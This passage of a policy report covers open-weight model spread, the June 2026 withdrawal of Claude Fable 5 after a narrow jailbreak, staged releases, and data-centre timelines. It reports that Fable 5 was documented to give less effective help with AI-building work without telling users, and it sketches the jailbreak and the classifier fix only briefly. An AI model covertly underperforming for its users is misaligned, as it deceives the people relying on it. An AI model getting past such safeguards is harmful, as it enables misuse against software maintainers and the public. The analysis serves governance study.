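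The largest open models have since become even harder to run at home. CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, gives the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as 1.56 terabytes. Smaller models, however, are becoming easier to run. Willison (2026) describes using the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 on his laptop. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) describes an extreme form of quantization that stores a model of the same size at 1.125 bits per weight and keeps about 90 per cent of its ability.

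The sizes and times below are approximate:

| Model | File size | Transfer at 1 gigabit a second | Memory needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 3.5 hours | At least 20 chips with 80 GB each |
| R1 | 700 GB | 1.6 hours | At least 9 chips with 80 GB each |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1, 4-bit | 20 GB | Under 3 minutes | One desktop graphics card with 24 GB |
| 27-billion-parameter model at 1.125 bits | 4 GB | 30 seconds | An ordinary laptop |

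People without the hardware can rent it or pay one of the hosting companies that Parikh tested. A shortage of chips therefore limits how many people can use R1 at once, but does little to stop one determined person from using it.

### Qwen's spread since 2024

Interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's spring review of activity on the site (2026), so R1's first week might have been a burst of curiosity. Qwen is better evidence that open models keep spreading. In its August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. People had added roughly 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of the year. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026),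 a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn review. That is about the total we would expect if the earlier rate had continued.

Lambert and Brand date Qwen's rise as a base for other models to the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. Meta's Llama models accounted for 44 per cent of new derivatives in August 2024 and 11 per cent by February 2026, when Qwen's share had reached 69 per cent. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

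About three-quarters of these downloads were of small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined. Lambert and Brand therefore also compare each model with others of similar size. On that measure, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss did about 17 to 20 times better than its target, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short, even though its developer is well known and anyone can download it.

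### What the counts leave out

Counts of Qwen derivatives vary widely by source. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged with Qwen's name. In August Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*), twice what Hugging Face counted that month.

Many of the derivatives Hugging Face counts are conversions. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, counts 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen, of which Alibaba's Qwen team made only 54. If all of those are in the total, they make up 19 per cent of it, and other formats would add more. Conversions do not explain Qwen's lead, though, because Lambert and Brand left out GGUF and MLX copies when they calculated its 69 per cent share. They also left out derivatives with five downloads or fewer,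 but still found a spike in June 2024 that was mostly spam.

Download counts are harder to interpret. Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads for Qwen over six months, but TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face had recorded 2.045 billion in 2026. Some of the difference may come from ModelScope, Alibaba's own distribution site. Either number is far larger than the number of people using Qwen. Hugging Face's public counter records requests for a model's files, so a program that fetches the same model every night adds a download each time. The count can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers.

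*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face's download history by Longpre and colleagues, deals with some of these problems. The researchers obtained records from June 2020 to August 2025 that count each user at most once per model per day. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which cut the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but kept 97.6 per cent of the downloads. For most of their analysis they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, vLLM, a popular program for serving models, downloads a small, outdated model whenever its developers run their tests.

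After these corrections, R1 still received 2.8 per cent of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, more than any other model. But the most popular source of new models was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models for desktop computers. It had 16.4 per cent of the downloads, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek's own page and 4.6 per cent for Qwen's. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes these repackagers as a new layer between the companies that train models and the people who use them. A company that announced a fault only to people who downloaded from its own page would miss a large share of its users.

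Downloads are also concentrated in a small fraction of models. In the study, 2,875 models, about 0.15 per cent of those on Hugging Face, account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. This group includes every model that ranked among the top 200 in at least one week. Hugging Face's spring review attributes the 49.6 per cent to only the 200 most downloaded models, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives nearly the same statistic, so both overstate the concentration. A regulator could cover around half of all downloads by examining a few thousand popular models, but would probably miss a dangerous model that only a few people downloaded.

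Usage data give a different ranking. OpenRouter, the service on which Parikh tested hosted models, records how much text each model processes. In January 2026 DeepSeek led there with 31 per cent of the text that open models processed. Meta's models had dropped out of the monthly top ten, although about a tenth of new derivatives were still based on Llama. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users, so its figures, like Hugging Face's, are incomplete.

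### Why nobody can take a release back

Runway, an American company, removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024. Other people who had the files uploaded them again. The leaderboard in *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranks one of these copies as the second most downloaded model created on the site over the following year, just behind R1.

If DeepSeek discovered a serious fault in R1, it could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it could not force them to, and it would not know who most of them were. ChatGPT's users got the older GPT-4o back without doing anything, whereas everyone with a copy of an open-weight model has to hear about the problem, decide that the new version is better and install it. Anyone who has built a derivative must also remake it from the corrected weights and test it again.

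Governments face the same limit. TNW reports that Beijing has been considering restrictions on overseas access to China's best models. Such a rule might stop future Qwen models from reaching foreign users, but it would not affect the copies they already have. Hugging Face could remove a dangerous file, or a court could order its removal. This would make the file harder to find, and would still be worth doing if most people had not yet downloaded it.

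Safeguards may not survive modification, even when the person changing the model does not intend to weaken them. The developer's safety tests on the original model are therefore limited evidence of how safe a fine-tuned or merged version is.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

An open release matters less if the model is far weaker than what companies already offer through hosted services. According to 凤凰网科技's summary of Hugging Face's autumn review, leading open models are two to five months behind closed models with similar scores. Even if a government persuaded all the leading companies to keep a new capability on their own servers, something similar might be available for download within a few months.

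The lag depends on the task. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the Chinese open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69 per cent of the problems, close to Claude Fable 5's 70 per cent and the leader's 74. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task, compared with $13.41 for Fable 5. But on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 63 per cent. Most of the open models tested scored below 10 per cent.

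For someone worried about help with weapons research, the gap in science is probably more informative than the near-tie in programming. That gap might close quickly, since R1 matched OpenAI's reasoning scores within months. How far open-weight models lag depends on some companies with strong models choosing to publish them, so the lag could grow suddenly if Alibaba or Moonshot stopped.

### The case for open weights

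Open weights solve the problem Facchini faced when most of the models in the first bias audit disappeared within a year. A researcher can save the file, record its hash and repeat the test in ten years. They can also study the weights directly, which a hosted model's API does not allow. 凤凰网科技 reports that, at the most recent meetings of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed models by three to one.

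The Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, argues that studying a model properly requires information about its training data and code as well as its weights. Developers are disclosing less of this information. Models with available training data received 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 but 39 per cent in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

Owning a copy also protects users from a provider changing the model overnight or switching it off, as happened to the hosted model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Hugging Face's spring review adds that governments can adapt open models to their own languages and laws and run them on domestic hardware. Hugging Face hosts these models and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but the advantage is real. The independence is still incomplete, because a country that builds its public services on Qwen relies on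 Alibaba for the next version.

People can also use their own copies of open-weight models for work that hosted models block. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse captured attack code with leading closed models after an AI agent broke into the company's systems in 2026, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. They completed the analysis with a quantized copy of the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. An attacker would value the same freedom, and could run a private copy without a provider noticing suspicious requests and closing the account.

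Whether a release is worth the risk therefore depends on what the model can do. A small model that sorts documents can do little harm, and publishing it helps many people. The case for keeping weights private is much stronger for a model that could give substantial help with a biological weapon, because nobody could undo the release if the danger were discovered later.

Examination before release suits open weights better than hosted models in one respect, because the examiner tests the same file that people will download. Examining every derivative afterwards would be impractical. If a regulator spent only one hour on each of the 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives that appear each day, it would need 23 to 27 examiners working eight hours a day, seven days a week, and they would spend much of their time on format conversions. It would make more sense to examine the original on the assumption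 that people will modify it, and to require a new examination only for derivatives that add a dangerous capability.

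## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: a hosted model switched off worldwide

A provider can withdraw a hosted model from its users, but nobody can recall the downloaded copies of DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, from all users worldwide within five hours of receiving an order from the US government. The model had been available for three days.

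### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and a restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was generally available and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 to all its customers on launch day.

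Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and the government learned of it partly by accident. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

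| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
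| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The letter did not order a complete shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

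### The government's concern and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, but David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave one publicly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

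The concern was reasonable in principle. Anthropic had said that its Mythos models' hacking skills were too dangerous for general release, and anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have had access to those skills. Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic's judgement about whom to give access to its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off one such customer when the government asked.

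Anthropic replied on the evening of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The company described the jailbreak as essentially a request to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that probably no provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models by this standard would stop nearly all new releases.

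Anthropic's later tests supported this account. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

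The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained. It is harder to judge whether a determined attacker could have obtained more with the same technique. Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying it, but the government has not published evidence that it was possible. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked who does such assessments, he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested both the original and the revised safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

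The two sides also disagree about how much chance Anthropic had to address the administration's concerns. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. The source at Anthropic said the company was told of a national security threat on the 1 pm call but given no details. On 18 June, in U.S. House of Representatives' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House asked Lutnick when his department had first raised its concerns and whether it had tested other models against the same standard. An outsider would need answers to both questions to judge the decision.

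Testing before release had not prevented the dispute. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. They found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but Amazon found a narrow one within days of the launch. Since testers will keep finding narrow jailbreaks, governments and companies need a way to decide which ones justify withdrawing a model.

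Anthropic has proposed a system for scoring jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Scores would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A common scale would have shown which facts the two sides disputed, though it would not have made them agree.

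### What changed when Fable 5 returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic announced no change to the model's weights, so the change was apparently at what Abraham and Bucknall call the system layer.

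*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that the returned model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding work more than before. These are anecdotes, and some users may have been looking for faults after the public dispute. But Anthropic had said that the new safeguard would interfere with ordinary work more often.

Fable 5's safety documentation said that the model would give less effective help with building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that on 11 June, before the shutdown, Anthropic responded to an outcry by saying it would make this safeguard visible. The provider of a hosted model can therefore make it worse for some people without their knowledge, as well as repair or withdraw it.

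The government set conditions for the return. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. He added that the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

### Why one letter was enough

Fable 5 ran on computers controlled by Anthropic and a few cloud companies, all of them American, and its users never held the weights. The US government could therefore cut off every user through one company in its jurisdiction.

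The same arrangement made the shutdown crude, because Anthropic could turn the model off faster than it could find out who was entitled to keep using it. When the government partly relented on 26 June, it avoided this problem by naming organisations. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, the new letter allowed the listed organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. Providers could apply future orders more precisely by checking every customer's nationality, but customers would lose some privacy.

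Restoring Fable 5 took much longer than removing it, mainly because the two sides had to negotiate. Anthropic had trained the new classifier by the time the government lifted the controls, and it restored the model on its own services the next day. The cloud companies' customers waited slightly longer.

The government could also act quickly because it used an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs an export licence, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually requires. Kessler said that these letters also do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Rozenshtein notes that officials had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

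It is unclear whether the law allows this. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, which is called a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's question is probably not a release, because the user never sees the weights. The rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. The government could reply that people can use a model's answers to distil its abilities into another model. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, because sharing a finished computer program is not a deemed export either, even though an expert can sometimes work out its source code.

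Rozenshtein thinks the government's position is at least plausible, partly because some dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology. At least one company challenged the order in court on 23 June. By then Fable 5 had been offline for more than a week, so the legal doubts had not slowed the shutdown.

### Who bore the cost

People outside the United States lost access to the model because of a decision their governments had no part in. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards, but British users lost access too. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes a European Commission spokesperson as saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What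 Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). That was an exaggeration, since Europeans could still use Anthropic's older models and competitors' models. But they could not appeal the decision, which is one reason for proposals to give a multilateral body some authority over such decisions.

The ban also hurt American customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred executives from cyber and technology companies, including Adobe and Google, asked the government to lift it because it had taken the best models away from people who repair software flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to search their internal tools for software that called either model, including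 tools that automatically switch to the newest model. It also warned that a replacement model might need its own checks against company policies and promises to customers.

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would do much more damage, and a government might hesitate for that reason even if the danger were greater. A recall does the least damage soon after release, when officials also know least about how people will misuse the model.

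The shutdown may also have pushed customers towards models that nobody can withdraw. Lawfare reports that the defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to "control their fate", while the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Both companies had something to sell, and neither statement shows that many customers moved. But each unexplained shutdown gives customers more reason to keep a private copy. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), written in August, raises the related worry that customers will avoid building American models into important work, leaving an opening for cheap Chinese ones.

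### Releasing a model slowly on purpose

In April 2026 Anthropic chose to give its first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, to 12 American technology and financial companies rather than to everyone, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers did. It then added about 40 American software companies, and later sent the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad. The general public first got a model of this class in June, when Fable 5 came out.

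The restricted release gave defenders about two months' head start, but it became harder to supervise as the list of approved customers grew. The government approved the 111 names, but Anthropic later added about 50 more, including the South Korean company that officials distrusted. A provider can easily enforce such a list, but someone has to decide which customers to include.

OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first released it on 26 June to a small group of government-approved partners. Chief executive Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The wider release followed in July.

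An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary version of this process, in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The Fable 5 order made it less voluntary in practice. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part.

Anthropic kept the two-tier arrangement for its next release. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI also staged the release of GPT-6 Astra that month, but planned to give paying subscribers access only a few days after the first organisations.

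Holding a model back can do less harm than recalling it, because customers cannot have built anything on a model they have not yet received. A delay spares them the disruption that Fable 5's users suffered, but people who repair software flaws also have to wait.

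## Data centres and chips: the part of AI that takes years

Fable 5 became unavailable within hours because it ran on chips that a few companies controlled. Every leading hosted model depends on such chips, and on buildings and power supplies that take much longer to produce than a new set of weights. The software argument is correct that a developer can update a model without new hardware, but developers have needed rapidly growing amounts of hardware to make each generation of models better than the last.

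### Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has probably built data centres faster than anyone else. In 2024 it filled a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 graphics processors in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that the company bought a warehouse in the city in March 2025 for a second site, Colossus 2.

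Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the construction of xAI's data centre from satellite images, drone footage and company filings. About 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors were running by October 2025. xAI had added 110,000 newer GB300 processors by April 2026 and at least 220,000 more by mid-June. The site then had 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electricity available to its computing hardware. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

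OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, took longer, as the dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* show:

| Stage | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| First computing | October 2025, 239 MW (8 months) | September 2025, 103 MW (16 months) |
| Over 400 MW | April 2026, 490 MW (13 months) | May 2026, 412 MW (24 months) |
| Over 800 MW | June 2026, 946 MW (under 16 months) | November 2026, 824 MW (29 months, estimated) |

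xAI started with an existing building, while Abilene's developers had to put up new ones. xAI also placed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency found the company had run turbines in violation of federal law. Some of the speed at Colossus 2 may therefore have come from not waiting for permission.

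Both projects are quick by the standards of other large hardware, and data centres are slow mainly in comparison with the software that runs in them. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large AI sites in Epoch AI's database. The weapons programmes in GAO's review averaged 11 years, though that figure includes design as well as construction.

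### Where the time goes

Developers can work on land, power and chips at the same time, so the durations below overlap. The power figures come from *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, a newsletter by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. The figure for fitting out a building comes from Epoch AI. The memory figures come from the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix and its parent group, as reported in The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*.

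| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Air permit for an on-site gas plant | Six days in Abilene; years for a "major" permit in New Jersey |
| Grid connection in Northern Virginia | Up to seven years |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine, the type used in large power stations | Up to seven years |
| From finished roof to working data centre | About five months |
| New memory-packaging plant in Indiana | About three years |
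| New capacity for making memory wafers | At least four to five years |

The wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia has grown from two years to seven since demand surged. Developers who can't wait that long build their own power plants. In December 2024, Crusoe, which is building the Abilene site for OpenAI, ordered ten turbines adapted from jet engines. Satellite images show five in place in September 2025 and a plant that looked complete in March 2026, about 15 months after the order.

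Land and permits can be quick to get, but a site also needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of power from the grid. Abilene already had a 200 MW substation from 2022, which was enough for the first two buildings. A second substation, for 1,000 MW, did not look complete until July 2026, 26 months after work on the land began.

On-site power has not clearly been faster overall. Crusoe built Abilene's first two buildings in 12 months, the quickest construction Cleanview had measured, but the site lost power or cooling for days at a time in its first winter. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses the grid, reached a gigawatt (1,000 MW) first. Crusoe's chief executive said its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with a typical $9–11 billion for a building without chips.

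Finished chips can arrive quickly. Oracle began delivering processors to Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks three months was enough to put about 50,000 of them into use. Making chips is harder, partly because each AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that give the processor fast access to data. A large model's weights have to fit in this memory, so a shortage limits how many copies of the model anyone can run.

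Tom's Hardware reported in early 2026 that the supply of memory wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, was more than 20 per cent below demand. SK Hynix, which has more than half of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), expects the shortage to last through 2030. Samsung and Micron each have a new plant due in 2028. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports that SK Hynix brought a Korean factory complex forward by 12 years and warned that even this would not meet demand.

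SK Hynix's Indiana plant has government support and a willing builder. The US government finalised grants for the plant in December 2024. SK Hynix broke ground on 27 August 2026 and expects to finish the cleanroom, the dust-free production space, in October 2028, according to *곽노정 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지⋯美 추가 투자도 열려 있어"* (Hwang, 2026). Volume production should follow in the third quarter of 2029. Even then, the plant will only turn memory wafers from Korea into finished HBM.

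SK Hynix benefits when customers expect shortages, because they are more willing to pay high prices and sign long contracts. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company took in a record $78.3 billion in one quarter. The company's forecast of a shortage until 2030 could be wrong if demand for AI falls. The construction dates are better evidence, since a fall in demand would not make a factory open any sooner.

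### The Texas pause

Governments can lengthen these waits. On 3 August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had audited the projects' use of power and water. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that data centres accounted for about 90 per cent of the requests. The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed the first study under its new process for connecting large users.

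Developers can't intend to build everything they have requested power for, and delays to projects they would never have built don't affect AI. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing capacity of 20.2 million Nvidia H100s. Those chips would fill about 18 sites with the capacity of Colossus 2, while the power requested in Texas would supply several hundred.

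The pause also had large gaps. Jacobs notes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that it exempted projects with their own power supply and those outside ERCOT's territory. In September Abbott also asked the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits, but the agency resumed its reviews in November. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre.

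ERCOT plans to publish its findings on 10 December. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules. A few months' pause matters little to a three-year project, but her moratorium could last much longer. Local governments can also intervene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* mentions that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has another site, has banned future data centres.

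### How hardware limits training and use

Hardware limits the size of a training run because a run's total computation equals the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. Colossus 2 can perform at most 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second. If a developer used the whole site for 90 days at 30 per cent of that speed, the run would use about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. A run ten times as large would take 900 days at the same site, and competitors would probably have released several better models by then.

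Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expects much bigger sites in Iowa and Louisiana to restore the trend. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years after its publication could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, more than twice what Colossus 2 holds. To train at that scale before the new sites open, a developer would have to link several data centres, which companies have done only at smaller scales.

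Hardware also limits how many people can use a new model on release day. Reasoning models tighten this limit because they write longer answers. On DeepSeek's mathematics problems, R1 wrote about 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. A company that moved its users from a conventional model to a reasoning model of the same size would therefore need roughly 12 times the capacity for similar questions.

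OpenAI ran into this limit when it launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It first gave the model to subscribers paying $200 a month, and Sam Altman wrote on X that the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run its models. He said tens of thousands more would arrive the next week, and subscribers on the $20 plan got access then. The shortage delayed wider access by only about a week because the new chips were already on their way. A longer shortage might have kept the model expensive or tightly rationed for months.

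A company can also rent chips from a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, according to the SpaceX share prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). The capacity was due to increase during May and June. Within weeks Anthropic obtained capacity that would have taken it a year or more to build, but the deal added no chips to the world's supply.

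### How much progress depends on hardware

Researchers combine hardware and software progress in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year, slightly faster than the fourfold growth for notable models, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3).

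Because the two factors multiply, we need logarithms to divide the credit between them:

ln 15 = ln 5 + ln 3, or 2.71 = 1.61 + 1.10

Algorithms account for 1.10 / 2.71, or about 41 per cent, of the growth, and computing for the other 59 per cent. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead, their share would be ln 6 / ln 30, or about 53 per cent. At the 60-fold rate estimated for developers catching up with the leaders, it would be about 72 per cent.

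These shares suggest that progress would continue, but much more slowly, if the amount of computing used for training stopped growing. With only algorithms improving, at threefold a year, a 15-fold gain would take about two and a half years (ln 15 / ln 3) instead of one.

The calculation assumes that algorithms improve independently of hardware, but researchers need chips to test new ideas, sometimes at large scale, as DeepSeek's failures with smaller models showed. If a freeze cut the annual improvement in algorithms from 3-fold to 1.73-fold, half the rate in logarithmic terms, the 15-fold gain would take almost five years.

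The 41 per cent estimate also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that both rates stay constant and that a doubling of effective compute is worth the same whether it comes from chips or methods. Training compute can also grow for a while without new data centres, if developers train for longer or move chips from serving customers to training. Effective compute also leaves out improvements made after training, such as the better harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score. The true share of progress that would continue without more hardware could therefore be well above or below 41 per cent.

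### Counting hardware and controlling it

Data centres are much easier to inspect than software. Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting the cooling units in satellite images or, when it knows which chips are inside, by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. At Colossus 2 in June 2026, the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the turbines about 900 MW. The company's filing implied at least 830 MW for the servers alone. The similarity of the three figures makes them more credible, although Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that one estimate in five is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4.

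Analysts can estimate the capacity of data centres across borders too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. The long construction times also give governments warning. Officials can already find on a map most of the buildings likely to be used for the largest training runs of 2028.

Regulators can learn still more if they control something that builders need. Before the Texas pause, the state's utility commission asked 377 data-centre companies about their use of water and power, and only 28 replied. After the state made grid connections conditional on the audit, ERCOT received answers for 93 per cent of 465 projects. The first survey covered companies and the second covered projects, but that does not explain such a large difference. A government could attach questions about AI training to the same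 approvals, although companies with their own turbines would have less reason to answer.

Satellite images cover only part of the industry. Epoch AI's database covered about 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, because it concentrates on the biggest sites. Several smaller data centres linked together could escape notice. Verifying an AI treaty would therefore require records of chip sales as well as satellite images, which is closer to what Baker proposed.

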